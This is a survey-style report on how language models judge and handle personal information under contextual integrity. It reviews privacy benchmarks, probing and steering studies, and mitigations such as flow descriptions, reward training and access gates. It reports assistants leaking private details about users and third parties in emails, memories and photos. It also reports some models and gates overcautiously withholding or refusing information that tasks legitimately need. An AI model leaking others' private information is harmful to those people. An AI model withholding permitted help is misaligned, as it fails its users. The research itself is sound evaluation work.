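| Parameter | Examples | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A patients' forum, a social network, a hospital | 10 |
| Recipient | An AI developer, a university, an insurer | 10 |
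| Data subject | The writer, a relative, a child, a colleague, a stranger | 5 |
| Information type | Illness, debts, religion, location | 20 |
| Transmission principle | With consent, with notice, for payment | 10 |

That makes 10 × 10 × 5 × 20 × 10 = 100,000 flows. To get 50 ratings of each flow, the developer would need about 167,000 people if each person rated 30 flows. The survey of ChatGPT users collected an average of less than one rating per possible combination of details. That was enough to estimate the average effect of each detail, but not to learn what people think of any particular combination.

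Language models might fill some of the gaps. They can rate flows quickly and cheaply, and their training data includes a lot of writing in which people complain about gossip, ask whether they should have kept a secret and argue about privacy laws. If a model's ratings matched people's on a sample of flows, a developer could reasonably use the model to estimate how people would rate the rest. Researchers have built several tests that bear on this ability, but they have taken the right answers from quite different sources.

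### Crowd ratings

Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, took most of their right answers from crowd workers. Their test, ConfAIde, has four levels:

1. The model rates how sensitive ten types of information are, with no context.
2. It rates 98 vignettes modelled on Martin and Nissenbaum's survey, each with an information type, a recipient and a use. It then rates the same flows written as short stories.
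3. It reads 270 stories in which someone tells a friend a secret and the friend later has a reason to repeat it, such as helping another person.
4. It summarises 20 meetings in which colleagues discuss a secret before the person it concerns joins them.

Five workers judged each item in the first three levels. For the meetings, the researchers decided themselves what the summary should leave out.

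The researchers measured the correlation between the models' ratings and the workers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. GPT-4 scored 0.86 on information types, 0.47 on the short vignettes, 0.76 on the longer versions and 0.10 on the stories about secrets. These results are for a 2023 model and are now out of date, but they reveal some problems with the measurement that would affect a test of any model.

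Models with similar correlations can differ in how strict they are overall. On the short vignettes, the correlation was 0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.49 for the version of ChatGPT tested beside it. On a scale from −100 to 100, the workers' average rating was −62. GPT-4 was stricter, with an average of −82, so a developer who relied on it would have turned down some uses that people accept. ChatGPT was more lenient, with an average of −40, so a developer who relied on it would have gone ahead with some uses that people reject.

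The very low score on the stories is also hard to interpret, because a correlation depends on variation in people's answers and there was almost none. A majority of workers favoured telling the secret in only 9 of the 270 stories, so a model could agree with the majority nearly every time and still have a correlation close to zero.

Five workers are also too few to give a precise average. Individual ratings in the ChatGPT survey had a standard deviation of about 31 points on a 100-point scale. If ConfAIde's workers varied as much, the average of five would typically differ from a large group's average by 31 ÷ √5, or about 14 points. The averages were still informative, since they correlated at 0.85 with those in Martin and Nissenbaum's much larger survey. But even a model that predicted people's views perfectly could not match these averages exactly.

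When GPT-4 expanded the one-sentence vignettes into short stories, people were more accepting, with an average of −40 instead of −62, and most of the models agreed with them more closely. This is probably because a fuller description leaves less to guess. Someone who reads that "your doctor" collects your social security number may imagine several reasons for it, while a story gives one. A developer who asked a model about "using forum posts for AI" would leave out details that people need to judge whether the use is appropriate.

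### Invented conversations and the law

CI-Bench, which Cheng and colleagues released in 2024, is much larger, with 44,100 items based on synthetic dialogues and emails, according to *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It tests whether an AI assistant can follow the context, identify the relevant norm and judge whether a flow is appropriate. According to *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), CI-Bench's main finding is that models could follow the context but had trouble when a conversation covered several topics or changed context. Some of CI-Bench's authors judged which flows were appropriate.

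*GoldCoin* (Fan and colleagues, 2024) instead tests models against HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and includes 214 real court cases. The model has to decide whether the law permits a flow, prohibits it or doesn't apply. This gives clear answers about hospitals and insurers. But HIPAA mostly covers health care providers, insurers and the companies that work for them. The right answer for Rosa's post on the Crohn's disease forum would therefore probably be "not applicable", which wouldn't tell a developer what the forum's members accept.

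Li and colleagues reused those 214 cases and added several other sources:

- 2,462 cases in which a European court or regulator found a breach of the GDPR;
- 675 samples of permitted flows, based on companies' privacy policies;
- 3,000 scenarios that GPT-4o wrote from an online questionnaire about the EU's AI Act;
- 70 American cases on privacy and technology, collected by the American Civil Liberties Union.

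Companies' privacy policies are reasonable examples of permitted flows in a test of legal compliance, since lawyers write them to satisfy regulators. Using them to test what people find appropriate would be circular, because a model would get credit for approving whatever a company had written into its own terms, when the developer needs to know whether those terms are fair.

The mix of sources also makes the European scores look better than they are. Of the 3,137 GDPR samples, 78% are prohibited, so a model could score 78% by answering "prohibited" every time. GPT-4o-mini scored 92% and the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 80%. DeepSeek R1 scored 91% when asked directly but only 48% when told to reason step by step. Because the prohibited samples are court cases and the permitted ones come from company policies, a model may also have learned to recognise the type of document instead of judging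 the flow.

Models were better at describing flows than at judging them. Li and colleagues wrote 147,840 multiple-choice questions about the parameters of a flow, such as who sent the information and who received it. The models averaged about 90% on the easy questions and about 60% on the hard ones, where the wrong options closely resembled the right one. A model's legal judgements became more accurate when the researchers gave it the correct parameters, and improved again when they added the relevant law. This supports contextual integrity's main practical claim, that a full description of a flow makes it easier to judge.

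| Test | Source of the right answers | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
| ConfAIde | Five crowd workers per item, and the researchers for the meetings | The model agrees with a few members of the general public |
| CI-Bench | Some of its authors | The model agrees with those authors |
| GoldCoin | American health privacy law | The model can apply HIPAA |
| PrivaCI-Bench | Laws, court decisions and company policies | The model can recognise what is lawful |

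Of these four tests, only ConfAIde measures agreement with members of the public, and its published scores are the oldest. The newest scores, from PrivaCI-Bench, cover models only up to around the beginning of 2025. None of the tests has published scores for today's strongest models, which would probably understand the scenarios far better but might not predict people's ratings any better.

Some newer research avoids the problem by giving the model the norms. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether one AI agent may pass information to another, and instructs them to apply the norms supplied with each case. This is useful for a company that has already decided on its rules. But a model could apply the rules of a patients' forum perfectly without being able to predict what those rules should be.

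### Asking the same question many ways

A model's answer may also depend on the wording of the question. *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2024) presents a method to deal with this. The paper uses "privacy bias" to mean a model's tendency to rate certain flows as more or less acceptable, whether or not that tendency is bad.

They used 6,912 vignettes about smart devices in the home, taken from an earlier survey. The vignettes combine eight devices, eight recipients, nine types of information and twelve transmission principles. In one, a fitness tracker sends its owner's heart rate to the owner's doctor in an emergency. The method has four steps:

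1. Write each vignette's question in 11 ways, the original and ten paraphrases.
2. Put the five possible answers, from strongly unacceptable to strongly acceptable, in three different orders. This gives 11 × 3 = 33 versions of each question.
3. Put every version to the model and remove refusals and nonsense.
4. Keep the vignette if enough of the answers agree, and otherwise discard it.

If 20 of the 33 answers (61%) are "somewhat unacceptable", the vignette passes when the researchers require a simple majority but not when they require two thirds. Covering all 6,912 vignettes takes about 228,000 questions for each model. The researchers used only nine versions of each question for GPT-4o-mini.

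If people have rated the same flows, the researchers can also calculate how far the model departs from them:

Δ = E[D(A, T)]

Here A is the model's rating of a flow, T is the expected rating, D is the difference between them and E is the average over all the flows. If D is a simple subtraction, a result near zero can hide large errors. For example, a model that rates sharing with advertisers 40 points too high and sharing with doctors 40 points too low has an average difference of zero. A developer should therefore check individual flows, or at least the average size of the errors regardless of direction.

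Changing the wording or the order of the options changed every model's answers, though GPT-4o-mini's varied less than most. Similar models also gave sharply different answers, even on flows where each was consistent. Two versions of the open model Tulu 2 with 7 billion parameters rated it strongly unacceptable for a fitness tracker to share heart rate with the owner's family in an emergency, while two versions with 13 billion parameters rated it strongly acceptable. The uncompressed models rated it strongly acceptable for a tracker to post the owner's eating habits to the owner's social media accounts when a privacy policy allowed it, while compressed copies of the same models rated it strongly unacceptable.

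Compressing a model to save memory does not change people's norms, so at least one rating in each of these pairs must be a poor guide to what people think, even though both passed the consistency check.

Most models rated flows to government intelligence agencies as unacceptable unless the owner had consented, and consent made many other flows acceptable too. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that the distrust of intelligence agencies may come from American writing in the training data, since Vitak and colleagues found that Americans trusted social institutions less than Dutch people did. If so, a developer that used one model to estimate norms everywhere might be applying American attitudes to Dutch users.

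The results for GPT-4o-mini changed between versions of the research. An early version reports that the model consistently rated sharing for advertising and indefinite storage as somewhat or strongly unacceptable. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that it rated the same conditions as somewhat or strongly acceptable, while the open model Llama 3.1 8B rated them somewhat unacceptable. In both versions, GPT-4o-mini accepts flows with the owner's consent. The reversal could come from a change in the model, the method or the way the researchers interpreted the results. A developer who used the earlier result to judge an advertising plan would have reached the opposite conclusion from the later one.

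Another limitation is that the method discards flows on which a model gives unstable answers, and people may disagree about some of those flows too. The method may therefore give no answer on contested cases such as training on public forum posts, where developers need more help than they do with clear cases such as selling medical records to a stranger. Better models may not remove this limitation. Researchers could usefully check whether a model's unstable answers coincide with disagreement among people. If they do, a developer could use the instability to decide which questions to put to contributors.

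### Looking inside the model

A model might represent a norm internally even if its answers are erratic. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, looked for evidence of this in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 500 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression either with a specialist to plan treatment or with friends at a dinner party.

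The researchers recorded the numbers inside each model as it processed a scenario, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from those numbers whether the flow was appropriate. The probe was almost perfect on pairs like these. It also worked fairly well on ConfAIde's vignettes, which it had not seen in training. At best, it ranked a randomly chosen appropriate flow above a randomly chosen inappropriate one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

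Wang and colleagues then varied one parameter at a time and found that the models represented the information type, the recipient and the transmission principle largely separately. A classifier that used only the part of the representation linked to recipients could identify which of five recipients a scenario involved, but did no better than chance at identifying the information type. This is limited evidence that the models represent norms, because the scenarios name the recipient. The classifier could succeed by detecting that the text mentions a journalist, even if the model represented nothing about what journalists should be told.

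A further experiment gives better evidence that the parameters matter together. The researchers "steered" the models by adjusting their internal numbers as they wrote replies. Without steering, Llama 3.1 revealed the secret in 24% of ConfAIde's stories. Steering for just one of the three parameters raised the rate to between 53% and 63%, while steering for all three reduced it to 2.6%. This fits the theory's claim that no single parameter decides whether a flow is appropriate, although steering can also make a model's replies worse in general.

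The researchers left out the sender and the data subject, arguing that these identify the people involved without directly determining whether a flow is appropriate. When they added both, steering worked less well. That may be a good engineering reason to omit them, but they matter more in contextual integrity. It matters whether a doctor hears about an illness from the patient or from her employer, and the three-parameter version cannot represent that difference.

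The labels also came from the researchers' templates, and nearly everyone would agree about the dinner party. The probe therefore shows that small models can separate obvious cases, but not that they encode an answer to questions people disagree about. The same models often revealed secrets anyway, so a model's internal representation of a norm predicts its behaviour poorly.

### Information about other people

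The chatbot user who asks how to support her sister with bipolar disorder poses a different problem, because the model has to notice that the conversation is about two people. Hussain and colleagues built IDP-Bench to test this. IDP stands for interdependent privacy, which means that one person's privacy depends on what others choose to share. The benchmark has 97 scenarios involving things like group photographs, contact lists and meeting notes. Each scenario includes a vague instruction to share something, and the model answers nine questions, each worded five ways.

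The researchers tested eight open 2024 models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had two AI judges mark the answers. The table gives approximate scores for three of the models on three of the questions.

| Model | Does the information belong to several people? | Who else does it concern? | Would sharing be appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 4% | 54–68% (range for the three smallest Qwen models) | 65% |
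| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 91% | 73–74% | 88–90% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 98% | 79–80% | 75% |

Six of the eight models scored above 90% on recognising that the information concerned several people, but seven scored below 74% on identifying everyone besides the main person. The two largest Qwen models scored between 91% and 96% on judging whether sharing would be appropriate, although they often failed to identify the other people affected.

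Those last scores are less impressive than they look, because the right answer was always "no". The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recognised that information belonged to several people only 4% of the time, yet it judged appropriateness correctly about 65% of the time. A model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether a model would accept the question about the sister, which many people would consider a reasonable way to get help.

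*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) has a better design in this respect. Its scenarios vary both whether the situation calls for a piece of information, such as a bank account number, and whether the person asking is entitled to it. A model scores well only if it both shares and withholds information when it should. A test of norms about training would likewise need to include both uses that contributors welcome and uses that they reject.

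### Are laws and crowd ratings norms?

All these tests compare models with a standard that may not be a norm. In a 2025 position paper, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu checked nine studies against four basic claims of contextual integrity. The studies, which included ConfAIde, GoldCoin and CI-Bench, had all applied the theory to language models.

| What the theory requires | Studies that did it | What the others did |
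|---|---|---|
| Treat privacy as the appropriate flow of information | 1 of 9 | Measured leaks of "sensitive" data, unnecessary sharing or breaches of the law |
| Judge flows by the norms of a social context | 0 of 9 | Used laws, people's preferences or general instructions such as "share only what the task needs" |
| Describe flows with all five parameters | 7 of 9 | Left some or all of them out |
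| Evaluate the norms themselves | 0 of 9 | Took the law or the ratings as final, or set the question aside |

Only CI-Bench met the first requirement. ConfAIde did not meet the third because its vignettes name only the information type, the recipient and the use. ConfAIde took that format from Martin and Nissenbaum, who had simplified their vignettes to make them easier to read.

The objection to using laws is that a flow can be legal and still break a norm, and communities may have expectations legislators never considered. Crowd ratings face the objection that they record preferences, and a norm such as disease reporting can be justified even if some patients dislike it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu see surveys as a starting point, after which someone has to investigate the norm and evaluate it morally. They also found that none of the nine studies had checked whether paraphrasing a question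 or reordering the answers changed the results.

The criticism still applied more than a year later, in October 2026, when Ganesh and colleagues observed that attempts to put contextual integrity into practice tend to rely on fixed norms from legal codes, crowd ratings or researchers' own judgement. They also noted that many of these attempts amount to removing private details from what users enter, as if the type of information alone determined whether a flow is appropriate.

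Several of the researchers who build these tests claim less than their critics imply. Mireshghallah and colleagues write that they do not intend to be "the arbiter of privacy". *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a computer, warns that its labels may vary between cultures, organisations and users, and advises developers to adapt them to the population they serve. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024), one of the nine studies, acknowledges that it relies on synthetic data and needs more experiments with people. It did ask its eight annotators about expectations across the population instead of their own preferences, though so few people may guess wrongly about what others expect.

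A test can also reveal failures without fully capturing a norm. If nearly all the workers would keep a friend's secret, a model that recommends telling it has probably made a mistake, even if ratings don't match norms exactly. Tests based on law can also reveal failures this way, since a company has to obey HIPAA even if patients would accept looser rules. Such tests are better at showing that a model is unreliable than that it can be trusted with harder cases.

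The critics' alternative is also incomplete. They suggest that academic researchers, government representatives and industry professionals could deliberate about norms, but they leave out the patients, teachers and forum users who live by those norms. To measure privacy bias, they compare models with ConfAIde's crowd ratings, the kind of substitute they criticise, though they acknowledge that such ratings may not reflect norms. It seems hard to test a model against norms without some substitute of this sort.

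The criticism matters less for a developer who wants to know what contributors consider fair, because ratings of appropriateness, unlike laws, are fairly direct evidence of that. The larger problem is who does the rating. Crowd workers who have never visited a patients' forum can say what they think about strangers' posts, but they don't know what the members promise one another or what they fear. Even if a model predicts the members' ratings correctly, someone must still decide whether a practice that most of them accept would seriously harm a few.

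### No test of norms about training

None of the tests described above measures whether people would accept the use of their data for training. Mireshghallah and colleagues chose to study what models disclose while in use instead of training data. CI-Bench and IDP-Bench are about what an assistant should share. Some of the European cases in PrivaCI-Bench may involve AI training, but their labels would show only whether the practice was lawful.

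The closest question is in the vignettes about smart devices. One of the twelve transmission principles is "if the information is used to develop new features for the device", which appears in 8 × 8 × 9 = 576 vignettes. A company that improves a fitness tracker with its customers' heart rates resembles a chatbot company that trains on its users' conversations. The tracker company is much less like a developer that copies Rosa's forum, because Rosa is not the developer's customer and the new product is not an improved forum.

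A model asked about Rosa will still answer, and it may give the same answer to 33 versions of the question. But nobody could say whether the answer was right, because checking it would require a set of realistic training flows rated by the forum's contributors, and none exists.

Such a set would not have to be very large. Suppose researchers chose six kinds of source, such as patients' forums, personal blogs and chatbot conversations. Combining each with four recipients, five uses of the finished model and four conditions, such as consent or payment, would give 6 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 480 flows, or 80 for each source. If contributors rated only flows from their own kind of source, and each person rated about 30, getting 50 ratings of each flow would take about 133 people per source, or 800 in all.

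The researchers could then measure how closely a model's ratings matched the contributors' and whether the model did better than always predicting the average rating. They could also check how well one half of the contributors predicted the other half, since no model could be expected to do much better than that. They would have to keep some ratings private, because later models could train on published ratings and repeat them.

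Even a model that passed would be risky to use for judging its own developer's plans. The privacy bias research found that models' size and training affected how they rated the same flows. A company could therefore make its model more tolerant of AI training, perhaps unintentionally, without any change in contributors' views. A developer that used a model to screen its sources should compare the ratings with those from other companies' models and have an outside body check a sample with contributors. Where the models disagreed, the developer should ask contributors directly.

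## Do deployed AI assistants follow contextual norms?

Suppose John asks an AI assistant to reply to his manager, who wants a progress report and a time to meet this week. The assistant can read John's email and calendar, and it finds four things that could go into the reply.

| What the assistant finds | Should it tell the manager? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The first draft of John's project is finished | Yes | The manager asked, and employees report on their work |
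| John is busy on Thursday at noon | Yes | The manager needs to know when he is free |
| John is having lunch then with a recruiter from another company | No | The manager doesn't need the reason, and it could harm John's career |
| A colleague told John in confidence that she is pregnant | No | The colleague should decide when to tell the manager |

Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) use a similar example about a recruiter in *PrivacyLens*. They point out that the assistant could mention John's job search if it had learned about it from the transcript of a meeting the manager attended. An assistant therefore has to track where it learned something, as well as what the information is and who will receive it.

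A model that can judge whether sharing information is appropriate could still share it inappropriately in an email. The tests in the previous section mostly measure whether models can make that judgment when asked. Other tests measure what a model writes or sends while completing a task. These tests use invented people and mostly simulated tools, because collecting real users' emails would itself invade their privacy. They therefore show how the models behind AI assistants behave, but not how often finished products leak real people's information.

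### Knowing a norm and acting on it

PrivacyLens has 493 cases. Shao and colleagues built and used each one in four steps:

1. They described a flow that breaks a norm, using the five parameters. They drew these flows from 15 American privacy regulations, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowd workers, and kept those that at least two of three annotators considered privacy-sensitive.
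2. GPT-4 expanded the description into a short story.
3. A simulated assistant worked on a request from the user, searching an imitation inbox or calendar. The researchers recorded everything up to the final message.
4. The model under test answered a question about whether sharing the information would be acceptable. Separately, it wrote the final message, and another model checked whether a reader could infer the private information from it.

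| Model | Correct answers about the norm | Messages that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 26% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 31% | 21% |

Claude 3 Sonnet almost always answered that the information should stay private, but revealed it in more than a third of its messages. Telling the models to protect privacy barely helped, reducing GPT-4's leakage to 25% and Claude's to 37%. Some models wrote about privacy in their reasoning but still leaked the information.

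The question is easier than the task in that it names the private information and the recipient, while a model writing an email has to recognize that a calendar entry shouldn't be shared. The correct answer was also always "no", as in IDP-Bench, so the scores may overstate how well the models understood the norms.

Leakage should be read alongside helpfulness, because Llama 3 leaked least of the nine models tested but was also one of the less helpful. It sometimes avoided putting private details in a message by telling the recipient to look at the user's notes. The researchers wrote vague instructions and placed private information where the assistant would find it, so the 26% figure applies to difficult cases, not ordinary emails.

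Those models are from 2023 and 2024. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) tested newer models on 200 similar tasks in June 2026. It counted omissions as well as leaks, because an assistant that leaves out the meeting time has also failed. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary instructions, and the second is for instructions that stress privacy.

| Model | Leaks private information | Omits something the task needs | Does neither |
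|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23% → 15% | 18% → 18% | 63% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34% → 23% | 11% → 17% | 58% → 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% → 30% | 36% → 33% | 37% → 48% |

Privacy instructions now substantially reduce leaks, although Claude Opus 4.7 also left out more of what the recipient needed. We can't measure progress by comparing the two tables, because Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios on which other models had already leaked. GPT-5.5 was also one of the two judges and may have favoured its own messages. The best model still leaked in about one in seven of these cases, even when explicitly told not to.

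### Stored memories

Many assistants store facts from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. This can save users from repeating themselves, but it also gives the model access to information about their health, debts and family problems whenever it writes to a landlord or a bank.

To test this, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, created ten fictional users with an average of 147 stored facts each. Every user had about 45 tasks, such as applying for a loan. A fact could be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. The researchers measured two things:

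- violations, the share of a user's facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them, when it attempted each task five times;
- completeness, the share of the necessary facts that it included in an average task.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 69% | 58% |

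GPT-4o revealed the least but also left out the most. GPT-5 was about as complete as Qwen3 with far fewer violations, so an assistant can be useful without committing so many. GPT-5 often shared the right kind of information but included unnecessary details. When writing to a financial aid office, for example, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14% of the unnecessary ones.

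Small risks also add up. If a model has a probability p of revealing a fact each time, the probability that it reveals the fact at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an assistant has a 1% risk of a violation on each of 40 occasions, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about one in three. In the experiment, GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25% when it attempted every task five times. A user who checks a few emails and finds nothing wrong could easily conclude that the assistant is safer than it is.

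GPT-5, not a person, decided which facts were appropriate. It played each of Alan Westin's three privacy types, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This limits the test to fairly clear cases. But agreement between three roles played by one model is weaker evidence of a norm than agreement between people, and GPT-5 may have had an advantage when tested on its own labels.

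In May 2026, *It Takes Two* reported that a new training method kept a small Qwen3 model's violations on the benchmark below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. However, *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that the benchmark's released data lacks many labels, which makes results hard to reproduce. It adds that researchers cannot freely rearrange the memories, because some make sense only alongside others.

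### Photographs

*MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) extended these tests to images, using 1,026 pairs of cases with one photograph for each pair. In one pair, the photograph shows someone in traditional dress at a festival. The photographer may send it to an archivist documenting the event, but not to an employer screening the person for a job. A model can't do well on such pairs by always refusing.

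When sharing was inappropriate, GPT-5 leaked private details from text in 20% of cases and from the photograph in 57%, compared with 41% and 90% for GPT-4o. But when asked to judge the same situations, along with those where sharing was appropriate, GPT-4o was right about 89% of them. This is stronger evidence than PrivacyLens provides that models fail to act on norms they can recognise, because a model that always objected would have judged only half of these situations correctly.

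The models usually leaked an image by attaching the file, which shares everything in the photograph, whereas a model writing an email can leave a sentence out. The researchers wrote each story so that the photograph would help with the task, even when sharing it was wrong. The results therefore show what models do when privacy conflicts with the task, a conflict that many everyday requests would not involve.

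### Describing each flow first

One way to close the gap between judging and acting is to make the assistant judge every flow before it shares anything. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* tested this with assistants that fill in online forms. Suppose a clothes shop's newsletter form has a blank for the user's date of birth. The assistant works in four steps:

1. It identifies the form's purpose and the information that would go in the blank.
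2. A supervising model writes an "information flow card" that states the five parameters, the context, the roles of the people involved and the purpose.
3. The supervisor uses the card to decide whether sharing would be appropriate.
4. If so, a second model fills in the blank. If not, the second model never sees it.

The researchers compared the assistants' choices with people's judgements about which blanks to fill. Suppose people think an assistant should fill six of a form's ten blanks. An assistant that correctly fills five of those six and also fills one of the other four has a utility of 5/6 (83%) and a leakage of 1/4 (25%). The cards did better on both measures than three simpler designs, one of which also asked the supervisor for reasons but not for a description of the flow.

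The supervisor shares information only if at least one norm permits it and none forbids it. It therefore withholds information when no norm applies, whereas Nissenbaum would then evaluate whether sharing it is morally acceptable. Withholding is a sensible default for software that has a few seconds to fill in a form, but it will sometimes make the assistant less useful for new kinds of tasks.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a similar method for emails and other messages. Its PrivacyChecker makes the model list each information flow, mark it "allow" or "withhold" with a reason, and then write the message. On PrivacyLens, this reduced GPT-4o's leakage from 33% to 8%, and the assistant could still complete its tasks.

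Microsoft also built a version of PrivacyLens with working tools such as Gmail. With an ordinary privacy instruction, OpenAI's o3 leaked in 17% of the original simulated two-tool cases and 24% of the live ones, which suggests that simulations can make assistants look safer than they are. PrivacyChecker reduced the live figure to 7%, but in live three-tool cases o3 still leaked 17% of the time with it, compared with 29% without it.

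The wording of an instruction greatly affects whether a model shares images appropriately. When Wang and Zhang told Mistral Large 3 to reason before sharing an image, its leaks fell from 82% to 9%, but it shared only 13% of the images it should have shared, down from 97%. The same instruction reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's leaks only from 80% to 69%. A prompt about contextual integrity worked better for both models. It reduced Mistral's leaks to 30% and Qwen's to 13%, while each still shared at least 90% of the appropriate images.

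### Training models to share appropriately

A developer can also train the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes similar answers more likely. Lan et al. (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used this method with about 700 invented examples. Their rule rewarded messages that included the details a task needed and penalised those that included restricted details.

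Microsoft's results on PrivacyLens show why the reward has to include usefulness. When the researchers told Mistral 7B to reason about what to share, without training it, leakage fell from 48% to 29%, but helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. After reinforcement learning, the model leaked in 31% of cases and its helpfulness was 1.84. Training did not reduce leakage in every model. Llama 3.1 8B leaked about 18% of the time both before and after.

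Tamber and colleagues criticise this method because it checks for particular words. A rule that searches for the name of John's recruiter would miss a statement that he is "considering his options". A model also decided which details to restrict, and no one asked people what they found appropriate.

Tamber and colleagues instead collected judgements from 599 people. These annotators compared pairs of messages, marked what each one leaked or left out, and explained their answers. Training then worked as follows:

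1. The model wrote four messages for the same task.
2. An unchanging copy of the model compared them in pairs, after reading what annotators had said about two earlier messages for that task.
3. Each message's reward depended on how well it did in these comparisons.
4. Very short messages lost points, since an almost empty email leaks nothing but is no use to anyone.

The researchers trained a small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, with this reward and with Lan et al.'s.

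| Training | Leaks | Omits something the task needs | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 53% | 19% |
| Lan et al.'s reward | 38% | 62% | 22% |
| Reward based on people's judgements | 29% | 51% | 33% |

Training on people's judgements made the model less likely to reveal private information without making it more likely to omit useful details. But two thirds of its messages still had at least one of these faults, and GPT-5.5 did much better without this training. The omission figures are also less reliable, because annotators saw the two messages but not the emails and records they were based on, and could easily miss a useful detail that both messages had left out.

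### Enforcing the rule outside the model

All these methods leave the decision to a model, whose output may differ next time. *Privacy Conductor* (October 2026) moves the decision to ordinary software. A responsible person or organisation writes a policy, and a gate between the model and the document store applies it. If the gate blocks a request, the model never receives the document, so it cannot leak it.

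The researchers tested the gate on an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people. To see a patient's chart, a doctor had to have a permitted role and be assigned to that patient. The gate's decisions did not depend on the wording of requests, so nobody could get an exception by rewording one. It applied the policy correctly to all 2,520 combinations of person and document. That result shows only that the software worked as designed, since the policy defined the right answers.

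In the more informative experiment, AI models labeled the documents that the gate relied on. Six models, one of them tested in two settings, chose the right level of sensitivity for 78% to 86% of documents. They were much worse at deciding who should have access, matching the human-written list for 23% to 80% of documents. With GPT-5.4's labels, the gate wrongly released a document in only 9 cases, but it refused 100 of the 259 requests that the policy allowed. With Claude Sonnet 5's labels, it wrongly refused 34 requests and wrongly released documents in 64 cases.

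When a model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. Some of the mismatches with the human-written lists may reflect reasonable disagreement, because only one person had labelled the documents, but the changes between attempts are harder to justify. A document's contents can show that it is a psychiatric record, but not which of a clinic's nurses should read it, so someone at the clinic has to decide who gets access.

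The gate would not help much with John's email. John is allowed to see everything in his own calendar, and the assistant needs the calendar to find a free hour. The gate controls what the model receives, not what it writes, and it treats each document as a whole. John would need a check on outgoing messages, or a calendar tool that shows the assistant when he is busy but not why.

The methods differ in who makes the decision and in their drawbacks. Their results come from different tests and models, so the figures don't show which method is best.

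| Method | Who decides what is appropriate | Reported gain | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing each flow (PrivacyChecker) | The model, each time | GPT-4o's leaks fell from 33% to 8% | Little, according to Microsoft |
| Reward for required and restricted details | A model that wrote the training examples | Mistral 7B's leaks fell from 48% to 31% | None for Mistral, but Nemotron omitted more |
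| Reward based on people's judgements | Annotators, as interpreted by a model | Nemotron's leaks fell from 56% to 29% | Nemotron omitted slightly less, but two Qwen models omitted more |
| A gate outside the model | Whoever writes the policy | No departures from the policy | None with human labels, but up to 100 wrongful refusals with a model's |

A company could combine a gate with the model's judgment. A gate can block documents that a particular employee should never see, but the model still has to judge which parts of a permitted document belong in an email.

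### When harmless training weakens privacy

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on a small set of examples to suit a particular job. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that this can accidentally make the model worse at following contextual privacy norms, even when the examples contain no privacy violations.

The researchers wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally effective replies. In one, the assistant asked before using information from the user's emails or files, and in the other it used whatever seemed relevant without asking. They fine-tuned copies of the same models on one set of replies or the other, then tested them on PrivacyLens and CIMemories.

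The drops are relative to each model's original accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 45% would count as a 50% drop. Among models that had learned to act without asking, accuracy on PrivacyLens dropped by an average of 70%, and GPT-4o-mini's dropped by 98%. The average drop on CIMemories was only 15%. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5% in models trained on the cautious replies, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drops.

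The experiments with existing datasets are more troubling than this result, which may not seem very surprising because the training taught models to use personal information freely.

| Fine-tuning data | Drop for GPT-4o-mini on PrivacyLens |
|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional experiences | 24% |
| The same, with irrelevant details about the user, such as age | 33% |
| Customer support conversations | 17% |
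| Computer code that prints its internal variables | 20% |
| School mathematics problems | 2% or less |

Models trained on the emotional and customer support conversations changed by at most 2% on a test of requests for clearly harmful actions, so they had not become willing to do anything a user asked. A model that had simply become more willing to say yes would also do badly on PrivacyLens, because the right answer there is always to withhold. The models' general knowledge held up too, so a developer who ran only the usual safety and ability tests would have noticed nothing wrong.

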